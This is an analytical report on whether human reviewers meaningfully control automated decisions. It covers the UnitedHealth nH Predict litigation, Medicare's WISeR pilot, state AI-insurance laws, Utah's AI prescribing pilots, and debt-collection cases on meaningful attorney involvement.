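The design documents could also provide evidence about technical permission, such as whether a user can replace the predicted length of stay. Elkins specifically allowed the plaintiffs to find out whether developers designed the program "to supplant physician decision-making". A clear answer would show only what the developers intended, and doctors may have used the program differently. Without the source code and data, the plaintiffs' experts will find it harder to test how nH Predict handles a patient with unusual complications. This limits what the plaintiffs can prove about the quality of the predictions more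 than what they can prove about who decided.

Projected savings could support an argument about power, though they are not direct evidence on any of the four questions. If UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth made financial sense only with shorter stays, managers had a reason to resist doctors who kept extending them. The company's lawyers reply that seeking profit is ordinary business and not evidence of bad faith. The records of pay, evaluation and discipline are better evidence, because they would show what happened to employees who disagreed with the program.

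UnitedHealth at first told the plaintiffs that its "Responsible AI Board" did not exist, but later acknowledged having an Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The board's papers could contain something close to an override rate if it measured how often medical directors departed from the predictions. They would be less useful for working out who decided if the board reviewed only the program's accuracy. UnitedHealth's statements to government investigators could bear on any of the four questions, depending on what the investigators asked.

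UnitedHealth had answered that medical directors alone decide to issue notices, while the plaintiffs say that coordinators recommend them. Elkins ordered the company to name the directors and coordinators for 300 patients. A list of names does not prove who made the decisions, but the plaintiffs can use it to seek testimony about what these people read, whether they felt free to disagree and how long they took. None of the seven categories specifically covers computer logs of how long a director had a patient's file open.

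### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate", according to Law360's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). They base the figure on their allegation that patients win about nine in ten appeals. In a January 2026 filing, their lawyers alleged a lower reversal rate of over 80 per cent for appealed prior-authorisation denials. UnitedHealth Group denied that this rate applied to its own denials, and said that part of the allegation seemed to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

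Even an accurate reversal rate covers only the patients who appealed. Two invented insurers show how little it may reveal about everyone else. Each refuses 1,000 claims and receives 50 appeals, and every appeal reaches the right answer:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 950 |
| Wrong refusals appealed and reversed | 45 | 45 |
| Correct refusals appealed and upheld | 5 | 5 |
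| Reversal rate on appeal | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| Error rate of all refusals | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |

At Insurer A, patients mostly appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate makes the insurer look far worse than it is. At Insurer B, nearly everyone has a strong case, but few have the strength or money to appeal. An outsider who knows only that patients won 45 of 50 appeals cannot tell the two insurers apart.

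A reversal does not by itself show that nH Predict made an error. The patient may have sent in new records or become sicker since the refusal, or the program may have predicted the stay accurately while the reviewer misapplied Medicare's rules. The figure of over 80 per cent also concerns prior authorisation, whereas most of the plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth ended a stay it had already begun to cover. A hurried doctor can make the same mistakes as a program, so reversals do not show which of them made the decision.

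Still, if the alleged rates are right, UnitedHealth's refusals were usually overturned when someone else checked them, which is hard to reconcile with careful individual review. Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those never appealed, to estimate the overall error rate. With 300 files, the estimate would fall within about six percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample and received no reply. Tunheim's ruling, though, lets the plaintiffs try to prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise without proving how many refusals were wrong.

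### The filings since March 2026

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the records. The company said there was too much material, and that it was too complex, to meet the deadline. Hilton reported a 30-day extension in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On May 4, Elkins granted another extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

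The two sides then argued about what the promise was worth. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, the plaintiffs said that members had paid premiums partly for a claims-review process they did not receive. One measure of their loss would be the amount they overpaid, which does not depend on whether a particular patient needed more care. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging in court a price that a company has filed with its regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known of their theory since 2023 and had raised the defence a year too late.

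On September 1, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins allowed the new defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on September 4, again denying the central allegations. As of mid-October, the most recent entry in Georgetown Law's list of filings was another scheduling order, dated September 18. At that point the court had not ruled on whether medical directors made the decisions.

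## Medicare's WISeR pilot and Utah's AI prescriptions: rules that require a clinician's approval

UnitedHealth wrote its promise about physicians into its own insurance plans. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, the federal government imposes a similar requirement on technology companies it has hired to review requests for treatment. Their software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. Utah is trying a different arrangement for prescriptions issued by AI. At first, a physician checks each prescription before it is issued. Later, the physician checks each one afterwards, and eventually only a sample.

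### How WISeR works

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers patients in Original Medicare, which the federal government runs directly and in which doctors have seldom needed permission before treating someone. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), chose 13 services that it considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

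A doctor who plans one of these treatments can ask for approval in advance. The company assigned to the state compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules and normally has three days to answer. CMS calls an approval a "provisional affirmation" and a refusal a "non-affirmation". After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. She can also treat the patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews her claim before Medicare pays it.

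Medicare's regional contractors, which normally process claims, receive payment for the cost of their reviews, according to a government decision reprinted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The WISeR companies instead receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request they refused does not end in a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from Medicare's average spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The discount allows for refusals that the regional contractors would have made anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, alleges that a company can collect up to 20 per cent of the savings, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). For an invented treatment costing $5,000, with a 3 per cent discount and a rate of 20 per cent, one refusal would earn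 the company:

$5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $970

The company earns nothing for an approval. The $970 goes to the company, so the formula does not prove that anyone pressed an individual clinician to refuse. But CMS tells doctors in a fact sheet that the companies employ the reviewing clinicians, and an employer can influence them through workloads, evaluations and pay.

### What the clinician rule requires

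CMS has described the clinician's task in several ways. Under its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a clinician with relevant expertise "must review every non-affirmation determination" but need not review affirmations. Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company must have a clinician conduct a medical review and "confirm" that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria before refusing it. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* makes the strongest claim, that any recommendation against approval "will be made by an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine".

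Someone making a recommendation has to work out an answer from the patient's file, but someone confirming a refusal may begin with it already on the screen and can finish without asking what she would have decided herself. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, tells doctors that its AI "can only affirm a request" and that a board-certified physician decides on every refusal. If so, the software sorts requests into those it can approve and those it cannot. For those it cannot, the physician might see the request with no suggested answer, or with a list of criteria that the software has marked as unmet, which is close to a proposed refusal.

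The guide and the request for applications cover some of the conditions for real influence and omit others:

| | What CMS requires | What these documents leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A medical review against Medicare's coverage criteria by a clinician with relevant expertise | Which parts of the patient's record the clinician must read |
| Time | A decision typically within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient | A minimum time for each review, or a limit on each clinician's caseload |
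| Independence | Disclosure of the company's financial interests, and a conflict-of-interest policy for its governing body | How the company pays and evaluates clinicians, and whether they see the software's result first |
| Records | A detailed explanation in each refusal letter, and a review log for claims checked after treatment | The clinician's name in the letter, and a count of disagreements with the software |

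CMS's contracts with the companies take precedence over the guide and may require more. A WISeR clinician should have much better information than the Cigna directors who received PxDx claims, because CMS asks doctors to send recent visit notes, test results and treatment history, whereas Cigna's system compared two codes.

The rule protects patients only from refusals. Software can approve any number of requests without a clinician seeing them, and CMS says it wants automatic approvals "wherever possible". About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which the rule allowed. There is a good reason to guard more against wrong refusals, which can leave a patient in pain, than against wrong approvals, which mostly cost Medicare money.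 But CMS also justifies WISeR on the grounds that needless procedures can injure patients, and nobody has to check for that risk in the requests that software approves.

Companies may also dismiss a request that lacks a valid Medicare number, duplicates a pending request or falls outside the pilot, and CMS states that they do not review dismissed requests for medical necessity. The guide separately lets companies refuse a request for "technical errors". Its general instruction to involve a clinician before refusing seems to cover these refusals too, although a physician has little to judge if the fault is a missing form.

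If a doctor treats the patient despite a refusal and sends in the claim, the regional contractor denies it. The contractor nominally decides the claim, but the company's earlier refusal has settled the outcome. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS's notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the office also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

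### Waits and refusals in 2026

Many patients faced long waits in the pilot's first months. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Maria Cantwell's office in April, gives figures from Washington hospitals. The University of Washington's medical system was waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that had taken about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Internal reports that EFF obtained from CMS mention a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

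CMS also found similar problems. On February 6 it told Genzeon, the company assigned to New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter, the company assigned to Arizona, after learning that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Zyter blamed technical faults and a late start, and said these "did not affect the clinical review process".

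According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Washington hospitals complained that refusals often departed from the clinical criteria and came without a clear reason.

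None of these figures measures how much influence the clinicians had. A delay may come from a broken portal or from a physician reading carefully. A high refusal rate may come from strict physicians, poor requests or software that nobody checks. A blank letter suggests somewhat more strongly that no clinician judged the case, because a clinician who had would probably have left reasons, but a fault in the mailing system could also have removed them.

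The totals also don't usefully limit how long reviewers could have spent on each case, unlike Cigna's monthly scorecards. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 refusals would take 5,000 hours, about three months' work for ten full-time clinicians. Two companies could plausibly employ that many. An investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were and how many cases each one handled.

The totals also hide what happened between the software and the clinician. Suppose that a company receives 1,000 requests, approves 700 and refuses 300. There are many ways to arrive at those numbers, including these two:

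| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by software alone | 700 | 400 |
| Passed to clinicians | 300 | 600 |
| Approved by clinicians | 0 | 300 |
| Refused | 300 | 300 |

At Company B, clinicians approved half of the requests that the software would not, so their judgement affected the outcomes. At Company A, clinicians may have read every file and agreed with the software, or read nothing. CMS proposed to collect measures including approvals, refusals, decision times and refusals that a company later reversed. These do not include the number of requests that clinicians approved after the software had declined to, which is where the two companies differ.

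As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, a reversal on resubmission does not show who made the first decision. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington with severe back pain, was refused a steroid injection on March 4 and approved for one on March 30.

### CMS's defence and the lawsuit for records

CMS says several safeguards discourage wrong refusals. It audits whether companies' decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria, and pays companies less if their decisions are inaccurate or late. It pays only once for the same patient and service, and the company bears the cost of every resubmission. A company also loses its payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal. If a company performs poorly, CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot.

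CMS has used some of these powers. It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer and demanded a corrective plan from the company, whose portal was not working on February 5, a month after it should have opened. EFF reports that CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix. These demands are good evidence that CMS was watching the companies' deadlines and paperwork.

The financial penalty for inaccuracy looks weaker. EFF found in a CMS guide to data reporting that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the invented example above, the company would still earn at least $873 for the refusal. Because resubmissions are unlimited, careless refusals become expensive for the company if doctors keep contesting them, but if a doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company avoids that expense and keeps the payment.

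Appeals have a similar limit. According to DLA Piper (2026), nobody can appeal against an unfavourable advance decision until the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. A patient who cannot risk the bill may therefore never be able to appeal. Resubmitting the request avoids that risk, but the request goes back to the company that refused it.

The audits test whether a decision was correct, so a company with accurate software could pass even if its clinician approved every refusal unread. A company with conscientious clinicians could still fail if they misunderstood a coverage rule. To check whether companies follow the clinician rule, an auditor would have to compare the software's result with the clinician's and look at what the clinician had opened before deciding. The request for applications also provides for annual attestations that companies comply with the programme,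 but these are formal claims too, and do not show CMS what happened in each case.

In January, EFF asked CMS for its agreements with the companies, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. CMS did not produce the records, so EFF (2026) sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act on March 25. The lawsuit would not stop the pilot. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages on October 27 in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. According to EFF's page about the case, the releases include the contracts with all six companies and applications from 66 companies that wanted to take part.

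EFF's main worry about the clinician rule is that people tend to follow a machine's recommendation. Experiments on automation bias support this to varying degrees. After the September release, EFF said important questions remained about the AI systems the companies use. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes similar pressure from members of Congress. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The law that funds the government, and with it the pilot, expires on December 11, 2026.

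### State laws on insurers' AI

States regulate private insurers, and several have passed laws about using AI to refuse care. Crowell & Moring describes these laws as requiring human review, but their wording varies in ways that affect what an insurer would have to prove.

California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other licensed professional must make that judgement, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law amended section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code, which the patients suing Cigna had already invoked.

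Arizona's HB 2175 focuses on the reviewer's own judgment. Clinical staff must "individually review" refusals of advance approval. Medical directors must "exercise independent medical judgment" and cannot base a decision solely on a recommendation from elsewhere, whether from a nurse or a program. Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 forbid insurers to refuse, delay or change care based solely on the output of AI or an automated algorithm. Indiana's HB 1271, passed in March 2026, restricts downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Insurers cannot use an automated system to downcode a claim for lack of medical necessity unless a person reviews the patient's medical record.

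| Law | Questions its wording reaches | Evidence that would help to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Inputs, and power to decide | The clinical history available to the reviewer, and logs showing whether she opened it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Power to decide; inputs and time by implication | Logs for each case, override rates, and instructions or targets given to reviewers |
| Maryland HB 820 and Nebraska LB 77 | None directly | Proof that a person took some part in the decision |
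| Indiana HB 1271 | Inputs | Logs showing whether a person opened the medical record |

A hypothetical medical director receives a proposed refusal, reads a two-line summary written by software, and clicks to confirm the refusal after 20 seconds. In Maryland or Nebraska, the insurer could argue that its decision did not rest solely on AI because she took part. She would fail Indiana's test, if it applied to refusals, because she read a summary instead of the medical record. In California, the insurer would have to explain how two lines let her consider the patient's history. In Arizona, her review would break the law because she relied only on the software's recommendation, even though she opened the case individually.

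If the same director read the whole file for ten minutes and still agreed with the software, she would satisfy all these laws. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement comes closest to testing whether she had any real influence on the decision. Its breach is also the hardest to prove, because a regulator can count the files a director opened but can't observe her reasoning. It could slip some plainly wrong refusals into her queue and see how many she stopped.

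None of these provisions, as described, sets a minimum time for a review or requires software that lets the reviewer enter a different result. A director without enough time or such software could hardly exercise independent judgement. Arizona's regulator could argue that this breaks the rule, but would have to infer it from general wording. Arizona's phrase "individually review" applies more clearly to batches. Cigna's doctors could use PxDx to sign fifty refusals with one click, which would be difficult to call individual reviews.

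State regulators can demand an insurer's records without waiting for a lawsuit. Patients in California may also be able to sue, because Judge Drozd allowed two Cigna members to use section 1367.01 in a claim for unlawful business practices. Patients in WISeR cannot count on state regulators or on such a lawsuit. Arizona is one of the pilot's six states, but its law is about insurers, and the federal government pays the claims in Original Medicare. CMS is mainly responsible for enforcing the pilot's clinician rule, which it wrote, and it receives most of the savings from refusals.

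### Utah's prescribing pilots

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a state-approved pilot that lets AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Nolla Health, which makes the software, says the pilot is the first of its kind in the United States. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the physician's role shrinks over the course of the pilot. Nolla could call the service "physician-supervised" throughout, even though the physician would be doing three different jobs.

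For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient can use it. She can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient if she sees enough of the patient's history and can reject the AI's choice. Like the WISeR clinician's confirmation, her approval alone proves little about who decided. But because she must act on every case, she could at least have real influence on each prescription.

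From then until the 500th patient, she reviews decisions the AI has already made. By the time she does, the patient may have started using the cream. If she disagrees, she can tell the patient to stop, which may prevent most of the harm, but she did not decide to start the treatment. Her review is more useful the sooner it happens. Within an hour, it is almost as good as prior approval, but after three weeks a patient with a bad reaction will probably have stopped without being told.

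After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample. Most patients will then receive a prescription that no physician has seen, so for them the answer to all four questions is no. The physician now supervises the system. If she finds a pattern of mistakes, she may be able to get the software changed or suspended, which would affect many later prescriptions. Her influence is similar to that of the doctor who writes an insurer's criteria, and equally indirect for any one patient.

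The early stages can justify this loosening only if they would reveal serious mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 100. The chance that it makes none among the first 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a perfect record at that point would be weak reassurance. The chance of none among 500 patients is less than 1 per cent, but it rises to about 61 per cent if the mistake affects only one patient in 1,000. Even at the higher rate of one in 100, a hypothetical weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a mistake.

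These calculations assume that the physician recognises every mistake she sees. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less closely, and her record of agreement would then make the AI look safer than it is. The most useful result from the first stage would be how many prescriptions she changed or rejected, and why. Having her write down her own choice before seeing the AI's, at least for some patients, would be better still.

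Limiting the AI to skin treatments reduces the harm from errors that are found late. Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, covers a much wider range of drugs, with an AI that renews nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Unlike with Nolla's acne prescriptions, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, but that judgement may be out of date. The patient's kidneys may have weakened since the first prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with it. The original prescriber's name is good evidence that someone once thought the drug suitable, but little evidence of whether anyone considered the patient's condition on the day of the renewal.

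Under Utah's requirement, Nolla's physician checks the prescriptions that the AI issues, whereas a WISeR clinician checks the requests that a company refuses. Utah and Medicare each required a person's review where they expected the worst mistakes. If Nolla's AI wrongly turns a patient away, there is no prescription for the physician to approve, and the staged checks, as Becker's describes them, would not bring the case to her attention.

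## Debt-collection lawyers and engineers: what a professional signature certifies

Unlike the WISeR and Utah rules, which require a clinician to take part, American debt-collection law lets a company write to people who owe money without involving a lawyer. But if a lawyer's name is on the letter, courts treat the name as a statement that a lawyer was meaningfully involved, and the sender may have to pay damages if that is untrue. Lawyers call this the doctrine of meaningful attorney involvement. It is about deception, while the similarly named British test of meaningful human involvement determines whether a decision counts as solely automated.

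The doctrine comes from the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), a federal law that forbids debt collectors from misleading people, including by falsely implying that a communication is from a lawyer. Judges ask how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand the communication, so that the law protects trusting people as well as shrewd ones.

### A copied signature on mass-produced letters

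In 1991 Christ Clomon received six letters about $9.42 that she allegedly owed to a company selling magazine subscriptions. Five were on the letterhead of Philip Jackson, a lawyer, and ended with a copy of his signature. A collection agency called NCB produced the letters, as Judge José Cabranes described in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The subscription company sent NCB computer tapes listing unpaid accounts. Software put each debtor's name and balance into a form letter, and machines printed, folded and posted it. NCB wrote to about a million of the company's customers a year in this way, and nobody there looked at a debtor's file until the debtor replied.

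Jackson was a real lawyer, and NCB employed him part-time for about $24,000 a year. He had approved the wording of the letters and the procedure for sending them, but he had never seen Clomon's file or any of the letters sent to her in his name. One of those letters nevertheless contained the statement "I have told them [NCB] that they can lawfully undertake collection activity".

The court ruled against Jackson, who had to pay Clomon $1,000, the most the law allowed without proof of actual harm. Judge Kevin McNulty later summarised its reasoning in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014). Unless a letter indicates otherwise, a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case, so mass-produced letters with a lawyer's signature will almost always mislead. The implied statement was about what Jackson had done, so it would have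 been false even if Clomon owed the full amount.

The lawyer's name matters because it frightens people. McNulty quotes a 1996 appeals ruling that a consumer who gets a lawyer's letter "knows the price of poker has just gone up". He describes a 2002 case in which a lawyer had looked at nearly every account, but only for a few seconds each, to catch gaps and errors in the data. The judges called that review "ministerial" because the lawyer had not assessed for himself whether the debts were valid.

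Courts have been reluctant to say how much review is enough. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Second Circuit Orders Discovery on Debt Collection Practices* describes a case in which a debtor claimed that one firm took in more than 55,000 new accounts a month. The judges let him seek evidence of this but declined to set a minimum standard of review.

Some firms tried adding a disclaimer to their letters. In *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (Cowen, 2011), the Third Circuit held that a law firm's letters were misleading even though the back stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the case. The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. McNulty compared such letters to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe".

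### Four seconds on a lawsuit

Daniel Bock had run up a credit card debt, which a company called Midland Funding bought. In October 2011 Midland's lawyers, the New Jersey firm Pressler & Pressler, sued him for $8,124.55. Bock settled for $3,000, but he also sued the law firm, arguing that no lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the case against him. The firm hardly disputed how it had prepared the lawsuit:

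1. Midland sent the firm basic data about the account, such as Bock's name and address, the balance and the dates of recent payments.
2. Software checked whether he was dead or bankrupt, whether his address was valid, and whether the firm already had a claim against him.
3. The firm sent him a letter and waited 35 days for a response.
4. Staff who were not lawyers checked the data again, filled in a standard complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit, and added it to a queue.
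5. Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints, compared the complaint on one monitor with a summary of the data on another. If they matched and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature.

Computer records showed that Gulko had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day. That total alone would have been much weaker evidence, since it allows an average of about 43 seconds per complaint over an eight-hour day. The computer records showed how long one named person's file was open, which Cigna's monthly scorecards could not show.

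Gulko rejected 10 of the 673 complaints, about 1.5 per cent, so he evidently had the power and the technical permission to stop a lawsuit, but he lacked time and the relevant information. The complaint in Bock's case began by asserting that Midland owned the account, though nobody at the firm had looked at the document transferring it to Midland. Nobody had read Bock's agreement with the bank either, although it could determine which state's law applied. The standard wording also made the bank look like a defendant, a mistake that careful reading might have caught.

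McNulty ruled for Bock. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer, by the time of signing, has done two things:

- drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it; and
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to form a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support it.

McNulty did not object to the automation, writing that the FDCPA "does not mandate drudgery". He also did not set a minimum review time. He wrote that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned about the card agreement and the ownership of the debt in some other way.

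Pressler & Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that nothing in its complaint was false. McNulty called the second point a "red herring", because Bock was objecting to what the signature implied. He gave more weight to the argument that courts already have rules against lawyers who file baseless suits, and that a debtor who is sued can ask a judge to look at the evidence. But he found no exception for lawsuits in the wording of the FDCPA.

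The firm appealed, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce the FDCPA, supported Bock. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) quotes their argument that "under any conceivable standard, four seconds is not enough" for a lawyer to form a professional judgement. The case went back to the district court, which ruled for Bock again in May 2017, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

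### The CFPB's orders against two law firms

In July 2014 the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, over the same kind of practice on a larger scale. CFPB (2014) alleged that the firm filed more than 350,000 collection suits in Georgia from 2009 to 2013, with hundreds of support staff but never more than 16 lawyers. It also alleged that one lawyer signed about 138,000 of the suits in two years, or roughly 1,300 a week.

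At 40 hours a week, that lawyer would have had at most 111 seconds for each suit. The Washington Examiner's *US consumer bureau sues debt-collection law firm* reports the CFPB's claim that the reviews were even shorter, because the firm had told its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on most cases. Such an instruction would be better evidence than the weekly count because it would show that the firm limited the lawyers' time on purpose. The firm "strongly" denied the allegations.

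The CFPB also said that the firm dropped more than 40,000 Georgia suits between 2009 and 2014, and the CFPB believed this was often because the firm could not prove the debts. If so, a lawyer who asked for proof before signing would have stopped many of these suits. But firms also drop suits for other reasons, such as the debtor paying, and the total isn't broken down by reason.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. The firm and its three main partners settled in December 2015, agreeing to pay a $3.1 million penalty without admitting or denying them. (In a separate case brought by a debtor, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Cordes v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C*, a judge did hold the firm liable, partly over a letter suggesting that a lawyer had reviewed her account when none had.)

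In January 2016 the settlement became a court order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016). Before the firm can sue anyone, the lawyer responsible for the case must:

- log in to the debtor's account with software that records the access;
- review original account documents showing the debtor's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed, plus the contract terms if the suit relies on them;
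- confirm, by methods that have proved reliable, that the debt is not too old or discharged in bankruptcy, and that the debtor's identity and address are right; and
- certify, in writing or in the software, that the suit complies with the order.

The order allows some automation. A lawyer can rely on a dependable database to check for bankruptcies but has to review the account documents personally. The login record is the most useful part for anyone checking later because it doesn't depend on the lawyer's word, whereas the final certificate is another formal claim. But the record only has to show that the lawyer opened the account, and Gulko would have met that requirement by opening Bock's.

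Smith Debnam, a law firm that advises debt collectors, suggested in *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine* that lawyers also note each review in the file and keep a checklist of what they read. A checklist would be fairly good evidence that the lawyer had read the documents if it required copying something from them, such as the date of the last payment. A checklist with the same ticks in every file would add little to the signature.

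In April 2016 the CFPB settled with Pressler & Pressler too, after finding that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. According to American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm Over Robo Lawsuits*, the firm filed hundreds of thousands of suits in three states between 2009 and 2014, and its website listed 19 lawyers and more than 280 employees. The firm won the vast majority of its cases, but a debtor who never responds can lose without anyone examining the debt, so the wins are not evidence of careful review. Mondaq's *CFPB Takes Action Against Debt Collection Law Firm and Related Debt Buyer* notes that this settlement also requires a review of specific account documents.

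### Weltman: lawyers who designed the process

The CFPB sued a third firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis of Cleveland, in April 2017 and later lost. This time the dispute was mainly about letters. The CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, said the firm had implied "a level of authority and professional judgement that is just not true".

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.* (2018), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, concerned a law firm's demand letters. Judge Donald Nugent heard four days of evidence with an advisory jury, whose answers did not bind him. According to his opinion, the firm sent 4.2 million letters between July 2011 and October 2017, on letterhead reading "Attorneys at Law". The letters went out automatically, two or three days after the firm received an account. The firm's own compliance officer testified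 that its lawyers did not judge whether each debt was valid or whether to send the letter.

But the lawyers had done a good deal of work before any letter went out. They checked whether new clients were trustworthy and obeyed the law. They had clients guarantee that the debts were valid, and examined samples of account documents to see, for instance, how the creditor calculated interest or whether a debt was too old to enforce. They wrote the letter and the criteria for "scrubbing" the data, which outside vendors used to flag people who should not receive one. Lawyers drafted the staff's procedures, the firm audited whether staff followed them, and the 20 to 25 lawyers in the consumer department were available to answer questions. If a client wanted to sue, a lawyer had to review the individual account first.

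This work can affect who gets a letter. Suppose a lawyer tells the vendor to remove anyone whose last payment was more than six years ago, and this removes 300 people from a list of 10,000. The lawyer has decided those 300 cases without opening any of the files. If she had chosen five years, the firm would have sent fewer letters.

Designing and checking the process may even catch repeated mistakes better than reading files does. A lawyer who studies a sample of 100 accounts might notice that a bank adds an unlawful fee to all of them, and could then correct thousands of demands at once. Someone reading each file for a minute might take the fee for granted. But the approach fails with isolated mistakes. If a bank credits one customer's payment to somebody else, the data will look normal and pass every check, and no lawyer will have considered whether that customer owes the money. Weltman's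 letter gave her 30 days to dispute the debt, in which case the firm would obtain proof. That safeguard is reasonable for a letter but poor for a lawsuit, because a person can lose a lawsuit by ignoring it.

The jury gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. It found that the letter contained something false, deceptive or misleading, but also that the CFPB had not proved that the lawyers lacked meaningful involvement. Nugent rejected the first finding and adopted the second, because the CFPB's only argument for calling the letters misleading was that lawyers were not involved. He went further than the jury and found that the lawyers were "meaningfully and substantially involved".

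Jackson had also approved a form letter and a procedure, and he lost. He did much less than Weltman's lawyers, but the letters also differed. The letter to Clomon had an individual lawyer's signature and referred to advice he had given about collecting her debt. Weltman's letters bore only the firm's name, described the firm as a debt collector and did not mention legal action. Nugent also asked whether lawyers took part in the debt-collection process, which is a broader question than whether a lawyer had formed an opinion about the particular debtor, as the judges in Clomon's case had asked.

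Weltman might well have lost in the Third Circuit. That court had objected to a firm using its title to collect debts when it was not acting in its legal capacity, and Weltman accepted that it was not practising law when it sent its letters.

The evidence about what readers believed was thin. The CFPB's expert, a marketing professor, surveyed 634 people who had used credit cards or borrowed money. Of those who saw Weltman's letter, 40 per cent thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw a version with "collection services" in place of "Attorneys at Law". The gap suggests the letterhead changed what about one reader in five believed, but the survey didn't define "review", and Nugent did not find the professor credible. Under questioning, the professor said he had been "meaningfully involved" in the survey even though others recruited and interviewed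 the participants.

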